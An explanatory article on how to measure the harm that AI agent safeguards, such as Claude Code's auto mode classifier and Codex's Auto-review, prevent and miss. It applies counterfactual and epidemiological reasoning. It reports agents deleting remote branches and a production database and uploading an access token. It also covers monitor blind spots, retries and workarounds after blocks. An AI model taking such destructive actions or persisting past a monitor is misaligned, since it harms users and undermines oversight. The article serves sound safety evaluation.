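# Counting the harm that AI agent safeguards prevent and the harm they miss

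## Agent safeguards and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change things on a computer as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, gives running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents as examples of what these tools let a model do. An agent acts through tool calls, each of which counts as one action. In a tool call, the model writes a request, which may be a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a change to a file or a request to a web address. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request.

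A safeguard is any check that can stop an action between the request and its execution. When a safeguard stops a deletion, nobody can inspect the damage that the deletion would have done. We therefore have to infer from safeguards' records how much harm they prevent, how much harmless work they obstruct and how much harm they miss.

### Actions that are hard to undo

Most agent actions do not need to be stopped. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude labelled the calls one at a time and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can undo a bad edit using version control, software such as git that keeps earlier versions of files.

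Version control does not cover everything a coding agent can affect. A force push overwrites a project's shared history, including colleagues' work. A command to tear down cloud infrastructure may also delete the data, and a password posted to a public site stays exposed even if someone quickly deletes the post. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some incidents from the company's internal log: an agent deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live production database.

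The severity of an action depends on its context as well as its wording. `git reset --hard` discards all uncommitted changes, which can be disastrous but does no harm if the user has already committed everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a severity scale for later reviews of flagged sessions, on which 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as a leak of its entire source code.

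### The kinds of safeguard

The simplest safeguard is a written rule that allows or refuses any command matching a pattern. Rules are fast and predictable, but they match only the text of a command. Anthropic warns in the configuration guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, that a rule requiring confirmation for `git push` misses the same push written as `git -C <dir> push`. A sandbox limits what a running program can reach, typically to one folder with no network access, however the command is written. The remaining kinds of safeguard involve judgment. A human approver reads each request and approves or refuses it, or a classifier (a second model that only reviews actions) does so in the human's place.

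Products usually combine several of these safeguards. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% had a human involved in some way, though its checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most commands and file changes. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which hands those approvals to a classifier. The blogger Willison noted the launch that day in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Each action goes through checks in a fixed order, and the first check that applies decides the outcome.

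Auto mode applies the user's own rules first, but it suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every command starting with `python`, because that rule would let the most damaging commands run without the classifier checking them. Next, read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder run without review, except in a few protected locations. Everything else goes to the classifier: shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project, and the launch of subordinate agents.

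Anthropic described the classifier at launch as having two stages. In the first, the model outputs a one-word verdict under instructions to err towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The first stage uses little compute but blocks far too many actions. The second clears most of the false alarms, leaving false blocks at 0.4% on Anthropic's internal traffic, but it also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked.

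The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the output of its tools. Anthropic withheld the commentary so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and withheld the output because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

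The classifier often has to check whether the user authorised an action. In one case adapted from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague, the deletion would be permanent, and the user may have meant only the local copies. A user can clear most blocks by naming the exact action, but a few rules, including the one against sending data outside the organisation, still apply.

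The session continues after a block. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its call, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After 3 consecutive blocks, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user sees approval prompts again. Unattended runs have no user to prompt, and at launch Claude Code terminated them at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working with the action refused, so one unattended run can accumulate many blocks.

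### Auto-review in Codex

The first safeguard on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands there, but it has no network access. Anything further needs approval, which used to come from a human. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the human's replacement, a separate Codex agent that approves or denies each request to cross the sandbox boundary.

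According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets a condensed transcript and the exact request. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it normally sees relevant tool output. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It does not see the main agent's hidden reasoning. If it denies the request, the main agent receives the rationale and must either find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex aborts the current turn (the stretch of work that follows one user message) after 3 consecutive denials, or 10 within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for a single retry, which the reviewer then examines again, taking the approval into account.

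Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and no reviewer saw them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask after the other 3.

The share of actions a reviewer blocks depends heavily on which actions reach it. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the equivalent classifier in the code editor Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, compared with roughly 1% in OpenAI's snapshot. Cursor's higher rate could reflect a stricter classifier, riskier work, or allowlists and a sandbox that removed more of the easy cases before review.

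### What the log holds for a blocked action

OpenAI's and Anthropic's software can record a decision when a safeguard approves or denies an action, and a result after the action has run. A blocked action produces only the decision record. For Codex, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists one event for whether an action was approved or denied, and another for how long it took, whether it succeeded and a snippet of its output. Cowork, an Anthropic desktop agent that also offers auto mode, follows the same pattern, and Anthropic specifies that the result event appears when a tool "completes execution".

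For a blocked action, an investigator may be able to recover the request, the verdict, often the name of the rule that matched, and, from the session transcript, what the agent did next, but this depends on the settings. Current versions of Cowork export only metadata, which omits the command and the rule name, unless an administrator opts in to more. If an organisation never changed the setting, its exported records may include the number of blocked actions but not what they were.

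Cowork also denies an action when the classifier returns no usable verdict or cannot be reached. It marks these cases separately from ordinary blocks, but it can still record a block when a check fails partway. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's list of recently denied actions omits some denials where the classifier reached no verdict. A count from that list can therefore differ from a count of all refused calls even when both are correct.

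The agent's next step after a block helps show how much the block disrupted its work. If the agent finds another route within seconds, the disruption was small. But the next step is weak evidence of whether the block prevented harm, because an agent told to find a safer alternative will look for one whether or not the original command was dangerous.

No log contains the outcome of a blocked action, because the action never ran. The record of an allowed action also contains less information than it appears to. "Success" means only that the command finished without an error, so a command that deletes the wrong database is also logged as a success.

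### Four cells and three rates

Every proposed action falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the safeguard blocked it and whether it was harmful if run. An action is "harmful if run" if executing it would cause harm, even if it was never executed.

| | Harmful if run | Harmless if run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | A: harmful action stopped | B: false block | A + B, in the log |
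| **Allowed** | C: miss | D: harmless action run | C + D, in the log |
| **Total** | A + C, unknown | B + D, unknown | all actions, in the log |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The false-block rate is B / (B + D), the share of harmless actions that the safeguard blocks. Anthropic and others call it the false-positive rate.
- The catch rate is A / (A + C), the share of harmful actions that it blocks, also known as recall. One minus the catch rate is the miss rate, or false-negative rate.
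- Precision is A / (A + B), the share of blocks that stopped an action that was harmful if run.

Precision and catch rate are easy to confuse because both have A as the numerator. If a safeguard blocks only one action in a year and that action was harmful, its precision is 100%, but it may have missed every other harmful action.

The log gives the row totals but none of the four cells. The allowed actions ran, so any harm they caused may be discovered with time and effort. Waiting won't show how the blocked total, A + B, divides, because those actions never ran, so someone has to work out the split by other means.

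OpenAI's snapshot covers 720 reviewed actions, of which 7 were denied and 713 approved. The log would be the same under very different precision and catch rates. If all 7 denied actions were harmful and none of the approved ones were, both rates are 100%. If 7 of the approved actions were harmful as well, precision stays at 100% but the catch rate drops to 50%. If all 7 denied actions were harmless and one approved action was harmful, both rates are zero.

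The false-block rate is less uncertain than the catch rate. Even if all 7 denials were false blocks, the rate would be 7 in 720, just under 1%, assuming the approved actions were harmless. If 70 of the approved actions had been harmful, it would rise only to 7 in 650, or 1.1%. When nearly all actions are harmless, a low block rate keeps the false-block rate low, but the catch rate could still be high or low.

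Each of these rates also needs a stated denominator. The same 7 denials are 0.97% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all 10,000 actions, and the table includes harm done inside the sandbox only if it covers all actions. The rates also depend on what counts as one action. Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of shell commands as a single action, so an agent that chains its commands will propose fewer actions, and be blocked fewer times, than one that issues them separately.

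### The human reviewer as the comparison

These numbers matter to the companies because the automated check is replacing a person. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. In the August article, Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

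The approval rate alone is weak evidence that human reviewers are inattentive. Most prompts concern routine commands, which even an attentive reviewer would approve. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of what it sees, and that rate isn't taken as a sign of inattention. Judging human reviewers also requires their catch rate, the share of dangerous commands they stop. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's August article, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode.

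Many users had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to the same article, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had rules that let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. Someone who has switched the prompts off has almost no other check, so a classifier that misses a fair number of harmful actions is still a large improvement. Anthropic conceded in March that the same classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command before approving it.

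## What it means for a safeguard to have prevented harm

The harm that a safeguard, such as a classifier, prevents is the harm that would have occurred without it minus the harm that occurs with it. Stopping a dangerous command usually prevents harm, but another check might have stopped the command anyway, or the agent might do the same damage another way.

### A difference between two worlds

Statisticians write such comparisons in terms of potential outcomes. Each case has one outcome for every treatment it might receive, although only one of those outcomes ever happens. For an agent's task, let Y(1) be the harm that follows if the safeguard is on, and Y(0) the harm that follows from the same task if the safeguard is off. Adding these up over all tasks gives three quantities:

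- Averted harm is the sum of Y(0) − Y(1).
- Residual harm is the sum of Y(1), the harm that still occurs with the safeguard in place.
- The prevented fraction is averted harm divided by the sum of Y(0), the harm expected without the safeguard.

To judge whether a safeguard prevented harm, evaluators need to specify what would have happened without it. Users who lost auto mode, for example, might go back to approving each command or might bypass permission checks altogether. The most useful comparison usually removes one safeguard and keeps everything else the same, including the tasks, the agent and any other safeguards. This is a simplification, because people who trust a safeguard may give the agent riskier work than they would without it.

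A count of prevented harm also needs an end date, because a safeguard may only delay the harm. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives an extreme example from epidemiology. Before modern life support, rabies killed everyone who developed its nervous symptoms, as far as anyone knows. But over 120 years of follow-up, it added no deaths among Americans born in 1860, because they would all have died by then anyway. Similarly, if a block delays a harmful deletion until the user approves it the next day, it prevents harm when counted over one day but not over a month.

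### Why the task is the unit

To compare what happens with and without a safeguard, we can start the same task identically in both cases and compare how much harm has occurred by the end. We can't compare the two cases action by action, because they stop matching after the first block. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents tasks in which they could send forbidden requests to a mock web service. In some runs a filter blocked and logged those requests, and in others they reached the service. Dhuri points out that the two sets of runs are comparable only up to the first forbidden request. After that, the agents have seen different replies, and an agent that meets the filter may stop or keep trying.

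Agents that meet an obstacle tend to look for a way round it. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents with and without limits on network access, file changes and system privileges. On tasks that remained solvable, agents failed by stopping early in 2.4% of runs without limits and 2.7% under the strictest limits. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and traced the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as building software from source when the usual route was blocked. These workarounds were ordinary engineering and did no harm, but an agent could be just as persistent in trying to take a harmful step.

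The safeguard's designers may also want the agent to change route. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials inside OpenAI. When the new route is safe, the block has averted harm and the user still gets the work done. But the block averts nothing if the new route does the same damage, and its log entry is the same either way.

Results for whole tasks can therefore differ from results for single actions. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard that checks each tool call against formal rules, using five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. The safeguard stopped every call that its rules forbade. A judge model still flagged violations of the company's written policy in 6.5% of tasks when the safeguard was on and explained its refusals, compared with 9.7% when it was off, which gives a prevented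 fraction of 33%. Some of the remaining violations involved requirements that the formal rules did not cover, and others were mistakes by the judge. A policy violation is also not necessarily a harm, so the 33% is only a rough guide to how much harm the safeguard prevented.

### Hard cases

A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider. The provider at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but Tom's Hardware later reported that it had done so, apparently in full. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the disruption lasted over 30 hours and effectively halted business for some of PocketOS's clients. Since the data came back, a safeguard that blocked the call would have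 prevented the outage and the cost of recovery. Blocking a deletion prevents almost no harm if a backup would have restored the files within a minute without anyone noticing.

Sometimes a safeguard stops a harmful action that a second safeguard would have stopped anyway. The first prevented no harm by itself, because the outcome would have been the same without it. The second prevented none either, because it never had to act. But with neither in place the harm would have happened, so together they prevented it. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, discuss the equivalent problem for causes of disease. They quote the philosopher Lewis, who called two events redundant causes if either would have produced the effect without the other, and the effect would not have occurred if both had been absent. A company deciding whether to drop one safeguard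 needs to know what that safeguard prevented by itself, while a company deciding whether to drop both needs to know what they prevented together.

Blocking a command that would have failed prevents no harm, however alarming the command looks. Among 45 of Dhuri's runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7, and in 3 of those the service refused them. Some of the refused requests came with a credential that lacked the necessary permission, and others used the wrong request type. A filter that stopped these requests would have added to the count of blocks without preventing any harm, so they would be false blocks by the definition of "harmful if run". That verdict can change when the whole task is considered, because an agent that sees an error message may correct the command and run it again. If the block ended the attempt, it may have prevented the harm that the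 corrected command would have done.

Suppose an agent takes a website offline, upgrades its database and then tries to bring the site back, but the safeguard blocks the last command. Without the safeguard, the site would have come back online, so the harm without it, Y(0), is zero, and the harm with it, Y(1), is an outage. The averted harm is negative because the block caused the outage.

How much harm a block prevents depends on when it happens. In the test workflows of *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a study of multi-step agent tasks, completed steps stayed in place when a failure came partway through, but a check that stopped a plan before it began left no effects. Some completed steps are also harder to reverse than others. *Atomix* (2026), which describes software for undoing agents' work, gives the example of a holiday booking in which the agent can get a refund on the flight and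 cancel the hotel for a fee, but cannot unsend the confirmation email.

In one of Dhuri's runs, an agent tried to purge a calendar, and the filter blocked it seven times as it tried four request types and more than one credential. The log contains seven blocks, but they prevented at most one harm. Such repetition is common. When the safeguard gave no reason for refusing, Sankar and colleagues counted 983 blocked calls from only 620 distinct actions. When it gave a reason under the same rules, they counted 719 calls from 526 actions. The number of denials also varies with the kind of obstacle. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit the privilege limit.

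Retries also make prevention harder, because the safeguard has to stop every attempt. If it catches five attempts in six and each attempt is independent, it stops all the attempts in a series of seven only 28% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier sees much the same request each time, but the risk helps explain why Claude Code and Codex limit consecutive denials.

### An invented month of agent actions

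Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000,000 actions over one month, of which 120 would be harmful if run. The safeguard blocks 100 of the harmful actions and 4,000 harmless ones, and it lets the other 20 harmful actions through.

The safeguard blocked 100 harmful actions. Another layer of protection would have stopped 15 of them, and in 10 other cases the agent did the same damage by another route after the block. The other 75 blocks each prevented a harm. Blocking harmless actions caused 5 harms, for instance by interrupting repairs.

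| Group of actions | Harms without the safeguard | Harms with the safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 harmful actions that get through | 20 | 20 |
| 15 that another layer would have stopped | 0 | 0 |
| 10 where the agent takes another route | 10 | 10 |
| 75 other harmful actions, blocked | 75 | 0 |
| 4,000 false blocks | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **105** | **35** |

The safeguard prevents 105 − 35 = 70 harms, so the prevented fraction is 70 / 105, or 67%, and the residual harm is 35. The catch rate is higher, at 100 / 120, or 83%, because it leaves out the second layer, the agent's other routes and the harm from false blocks.

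Two rates in the invented example follow figures Anthropic published in March 2026. Anthropic measured the 0.4% false-block rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the 17% miss rate on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Everything else is made up, including the number of harmful actions, so the 67% is not an estimate for any real product.

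The invented example also assumes that each harmful action belongs to a different task and appears once, with no retries. When an agent takes another route, the replacement action does not count again among the 120. The second layer would stop only those 15 actions, so removing it alone would change nothing. Removing both layers would raise the harms from 35 to 120, so together they avert 85. Counted separately, the safeguard averts 70 and the second layer averts none. Their sum is 15 short of 85 because those 15 harms occur only if both layers are missing.

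The prevented fraction, which describes what a safeguard has already done, is easy to confuse with the preventable fraction, which describes what wider use would add. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) defines the preventable fraction as the share of observed cases that would disappear if everyone received the treatment. Suppose the company in the invented example had switched the safeguard on for a random half of its tasks. It would expect about 70 harms instead of 105, so the prevented fraction would be 33%. Extending the safeguard to the other half would remove another 35 of those 70, so the preventable fraction would be 50%.

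### Knowing the total without knowing the cases

The company in the invented example might learn both totals by comparing two similar groups of tasks, one with the safeguard and one without. It would then know that the safeguard reduced the number of harms by 70, but not which blocks prevented harm. The totals would be the same whether the safeguard prevented 70 harms and caused none, or prevented 100 and caused 30.

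Greenland and Robins illustrate this problem with an example of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the exposure. The radiation may have caused six cases and had nothing to do with the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, harming all 24 soldiers, six of whom would otherwise have fallen ill after the 20 years were up. Both explanations fit the data exactly, and only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia, not a larger study, could distinguish between them.

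The argument also applies to treatments that prevent disease. A good comparison group shows how many fewer cases there were with the treatment, but not how many people the treatment helped in some way, because the treatment may also have delayed the disease in people who still became ill before the study ended. The same problem applies to safeguards, although an investigator who can read an agent's commands and rebuild its environment may learn more about a single incident than a doctor can about one case of leukaemia.

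Gonçalves and Suzuki draw a related distinction between the net change in the number of cases and the share of individual cases that a treatment would remove. In the invented example, the safeguard removes 75 of the 105 harms that would otherwise occur, or 71%, but it adds 5 new ones, so the net reduction is 70, or 67%. The company can calculate the net figure from the two totals, but to calculate the 71% it would also have to know how many harms the false blocks caused.

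In the invented example, 75% of the blocks on harmful actions prevented a harm, but fewer than 2% of all blocks did. The 67% is therefore also not the chance that any given block prevented harm. The review *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes a similar common fallacy, which is to treat a fraction of a population's disease rate as the probability that an exposure caused one person's illness.

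### Weighting by severity

A plain count gives the loss of an afternoon's work the same weight as the leak of a customer database. To account for severity, we can let Y(0) and Y(1) stand for the damage a task does, in money or hours of lost work, and add up the differences as before. This also covers partial prevention, such as when a safeguard blocks an action and the agent then finds a less damaging route.

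A rating scale is not enough to measure how much harm a safeguard prevented. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 10, a rating of 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company, which is surely worse than ten incidents rated 1. Greenland and Robins make a similar point about counting deaths. Tay-Sachs disease kills in early childhood, while people with the gene for Huntington's disease usually live well into adulthood. Each condition causes nearly all deaths among the people affected, so the share of deaths doesn't show the difference between them. They suggest measuring expected years of life lost when timing matters.

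One very large harm can determine the result when harms are weighted by size. Suppose that every harm in the invented example has a weight of 1, except for a single catastrophe with a weight of 1,000. Whichever harm is the catastrophe, the count is still 105 harms without the safeguard and 35 with it, a prevented fraction of 67%, but the weighted result varies greatly depending on which harm it is.

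| Where the catastrophe falls | Damage without the safeguard | Damage with the safeguard | Prevented fraction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Among the 75 prevented harms | 1,104 | 35 | 97% |
| Among the 20 harmful actions that get through | 1,104 | 1,034 | 6% |
| Among the 5 harms from false blocks | 105 | 1,034 | −885% |

In the last row, the safeguard prevents 75 harms and causes only 5, but those 5 do far more damage than the 75 would have done. A company may therefore learn more from investigating what happened with its few most dangerous actions than from counting the rest more accurately.

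Severity also determines how much each kind of work contributes to the overall figure. Gonçalves and Suzuki show that the preventable fraction for a population is an average of the fractions for its subgroups, weighted by each group's share of the cases. In their hypothetical trial, the highest-risk group made up half of the participants but had 66% of the cases, so its result received 66% of the weight. In a safeguard's prevented fraction, each kind of work is weighted by its share of the damage expected without the safeguard. If work on production systems accounts for 1% of tasks but 90% of that damage, a safeguard that prevents all the harm in other tasks but none on production systems has a prevented fraction of 10%.

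## What a count of blocked actions does and does not show

A company can read the number of blocked actions from its safeguard's log, so this is often the first safety figure it publishes. Google, for instance, puts the number of ads it blocked in 2025, 8.3 billion, at the top of its transparency website. Such a figure equals the number of harms prevented only if several assumptions hold, and most of them fail in practice.

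### From blocks to harms

In the invented example, the safeguard blocks 4,100 actions and prevents 70 harms. The table starts with the 4,100 blocks and corrects that number for each premise in turn.

| Premise | In the invented example | Number left |
|---|---|---:|
| Each block in the log is a separate attempt | True by assumption | 4,100 |
| Each blocked action was harmful if run | 4,000 were harmless | 100 |
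| Nothing else would have stopped the action | Another layer would have stopped 15 | 85 |
| The agent did not do the same damage another way | It did so in 10 cases | 75 |
| The blocks caused no harm themselves | False blocks caused 5 harms | 70 |

False blocks account for nearly all of the difference. The company logs about 59 blocks for every harm averted, but this ratio can't be applied elsewhere because it depends on how many harmful actions the agents propose. With ten times as many harmful actions and the same rates, there would be about 5,000 blocks and 745 harms averted, or about 7 blocks per harm averted. The invented example also assumes that each block is a separate attempt, whereas real logs can contain several blocks for one attempt because agents retry. In Dhuri's tests, 5 attempts produced 11 blocked requests.

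The count can also understate the harm prevented. If a block ends a session in which the agent would have taken three more harmful steps, it prevents four harmful steps but is counted once. And an agent told in its instructions that it has no network access may never try to send data out, so the restriction prevents leaks without producing any blocks.

### What makes the count rise

The number of blocks equals the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that the safeguard blocks each one. In the invented month, that is 1,000,000 × 0.41% = 4,100. The 0.41% is an average over harmful and harmless actions, which the safeguard treats very differently, so it helps to separate them:

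blocks = (harmful actions × catch rate) + (harmless actions × false-block rate)

= (120 × 83.3%) + (999,880 × 0.4%) ≈ 100 + 4,000

The next table changes one thing at a time and leaves the other assumptions as they were.

| Change to the invented month | Blocks | Harms averted | Residual harms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4,100 | 70 | 35 |
| The agent proposes twice as many harmful actions | 4,200 | 145 | 65 |
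| A stricter rule doubles false blocks and catches nothing more | 8,100 | 65 | 40 |
| The agent repeats each blocked action once, and the safeguard blocks it again | 8,200 | 70 | 35 |
| The safeguard catches only 20 harmful actions, not 100 | 4,020 | 10 | 95 |
| The agent proposes no harmful actions | 4,000 | −5 | 5 |

The stricter rule and the retries each roughly double the count of blocked actions without averting any more harm. In the most serious change, the safeguard misses most of the harmful actions and averted harm falls from 70 to 10, but the count drops by only 80 in 4,100, which could easily be chance.

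Averted harm can also rise when safety is getting worse. If an agent becomes more dangerous, the company can truthfully report more blocks and more harm averted, even though more harm is getting through.

### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions

The Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues contains only 7 denials, so we can consider what happened after each. That number depends on the sandbox settings. If an administrator narrowed the sandbox so that twice as many actions needed approval, and the reviewer denied the same share, the same work would produce 14 denials. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios vary with the use case, the environment and the sandbox configuration.

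After 4 of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route. That suggests little disruption, but it doesn't show that the original requests were dangerous.

After the other 3, Codex stopped and asked the user, whose answer would help a good deal in judging whether the denial prevented harm. If the user approves the action, the denial was a false block if the action does no harm, and only delayed the harm if it does damage. A refusal is better evidence of prevented harm than the denial alone, because someone who knows the task has judged the action unwanted, although people refuse harmless actions too. The snapshot gives only the number of times Codex asked, so even if each action could do at most one harm, the 7 denials may have prevented between 0 and 7 harms.

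The snapshot is much more informative about interruptions. Codex would have stopped for the user 720 times in manual mode but stopped 3 times with Auto-review, a 240-fold reduction. This is close to the roughly 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report for Codex sessions. They measure usability by the approval rate on real traffic, 99.1%, but test safety separately on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations.

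### Gusto's one session in ten

Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from a similar figure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports on Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses. A Gusto team analyzed its session transcripts and found that about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial by auto mode. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

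False blocks alone could produce Gusto's figure of 10%. Anthropic's measured false-block rate in March was 0.4%. If each action has that chance of a false block, independently of the others, a session of *n* harmless actions has a probability of 1 − 0.996ⁿ of containing at least one, which reaches 10% at about 26 actions. If Gusto's sessions are typically that long, we would expect a figure of about 10% even if its agents never proposed anything harmful. Gusto's own false-block rate may be quite different, so the calculation doesn't show that the denials were mistakes, but we can't tell from the 10% alone whether they were.

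The figure also doesn't show that auto mode avoids slowing legitimate work, since a false block may have interrupted a legitimate task in any of those sessions.

To support Anthropic's conclusion, someone would have to take a random sample of the denials, judge what each action would have done, and check whether the agent later did the same thing another way or the user approved it after all. Gusto also sends its agents' traffic with outside tools through a proxy that has its own checks, and the proxy might have stopped some of these actions without auto mode. A comparison with similar sessions that had the proxy but not auto mode would show how much auto mode added. To support the claim about legitimate tasks, Gusto would need to measure how much time users lost after denials and how many tasks they abandoned.

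Users' impressions help a little. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that the classifier was right when it stopped him, because the agent was drifting from what he had asked for. But drifting from a request is not necessarily harmful, and Kunsman was describing rare events in his own work. When he works on production infrastructure, he turns auto mode off and checks each tool call by hand. A count of auto mode's denials therefore leaves out some of the work in which a block could prevent the most damage.

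### Defibrillator shocks and sudden deaths

Cardiologists faced the same problem with implantable defibrillators, which monitor the heart and deliver a shock when they detect a dangerous rhythm. Earlier trials had used shocks as a proxy for sudden cardiac deaths, on the assumption that the number of shocks matched the number of extra deaths among patients without the device.

Ellenbogen, Levine and colleagues (2006), in *Are Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks a Surrogate for Sudden Cardiac Death*, tested that assumption with data from DEFINITE, a trial that randomly assigned 458 patients with a disease of the heart muscle to standard treatment, either alone or with a defibrillator. Among the 229 patients with a defibrillator, 33 received a total of 70 appropriate shocks, meaning shocks for a genuinely dangerous rhythm. The match with the 70 harms in the invented example is a coincidence.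 The control group had 15 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests, and the defibrillator group had 3. The groups were the same size, so the devices prevented about 12 of these events, or one for every six shocks. Counting the 33 patients who were shocked, instead of the shocks, removes the repeats but still gives nearly three times the number of events prevented.

Patients with a defibrillator had shocks or sudden deaths at about twice the rate of the control group (hazard ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 3.89). If every shock had replaced a death, the two rates should have been about equal. When the researchers also counted fainting, the ratio fell to 1.20 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Ellenbogen and colleagues concluded that the abnormal heart rhythms that trigger shocks often stop without treatment. Some patients in the control group had probably fainted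 and recovered during episodes that a defibrillator would have ended with a shock.

The devices had identified the rhythm correctly, so these shocks were not false alarms in the ordinary sense. An agent's safeguard can likewise follow its rules and block a command that would have done no damage, such as one that deletes files nobody needs. An audit that checks only whether each block followed the rules would therefore overstate the harm prevented.

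Defibrillators do prevent sudden deaths. *Who Benefits From a Defibrillator*, a review of the trials, reports that they cut the risk by 80% in the DEFINITE trial, although the confidence interval is wide (29% to 94%) because there were so few deaths. *Time to rethink ICD indications in non-ischaemic cardiomyopathy* pools DEFINITE with a larger trial, DANISH, and estimates a 56% reduction. Researchers could estimate these reductions because the trials had control groups. A count of shocks would not have been enough.

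### What platforms publish beside removals

The number of removals an online platform reports depends on what it counts and how. Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* reports that YouTube removed 11.15 million videos for breaking its rules between April and June 2026. Another 86.68 million were removed because YouTube closed the channels that had posted them. YouTube also changed its counting method in the second quarter of 2025 and now counts a closed channel only once, even if it broke several rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

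A fall in removals is just as hard to interpret. It can mean more harm, but removals also fall when people post less prohibited content or when moderators remove fewer posts by mistake. After Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its approach and took less action in several areas, Social Media Today argued that this meant more harm, but the drop alone doesn't establish that.

Both companies now also estimate how much prohibited content remains. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's violative view rate as the estimated proportion of video views in a quarter that violate the site's guidelines, excluding spam. Google estimates the rate by having reviewers judge the videos in a sample of views. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that a prohibited video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views may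 do less harm than one that reaches thousands of people within hours of being posted. The first rate YouTube announced, for the last quarter of 2020, was 0.16% to 0.18%. The NZ Herald reported that it had been 0.63% to 0.72% three years earlier.

Meta also has reviewers label samples of content, and it calls its measure prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier, a rise Meta attributes to world events. Over the same period, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes that drop to its use of language models to close gaps in enforcement.

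These rates also have weaknesses. YouTube's rate goes up when the company bans something new, and it rose slightly after the company tightened its gambling rules in 2025. Reviewers also affect the rates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a rise in measured nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, to changes in reviewers' training and procedures. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* acknowledges that the confidence intervals for its rate don't account for reviewers' mistakes. A small percentage of a very large number of views can still be a large number, and the NZ Herald noted that YouTube declined to publish the total.

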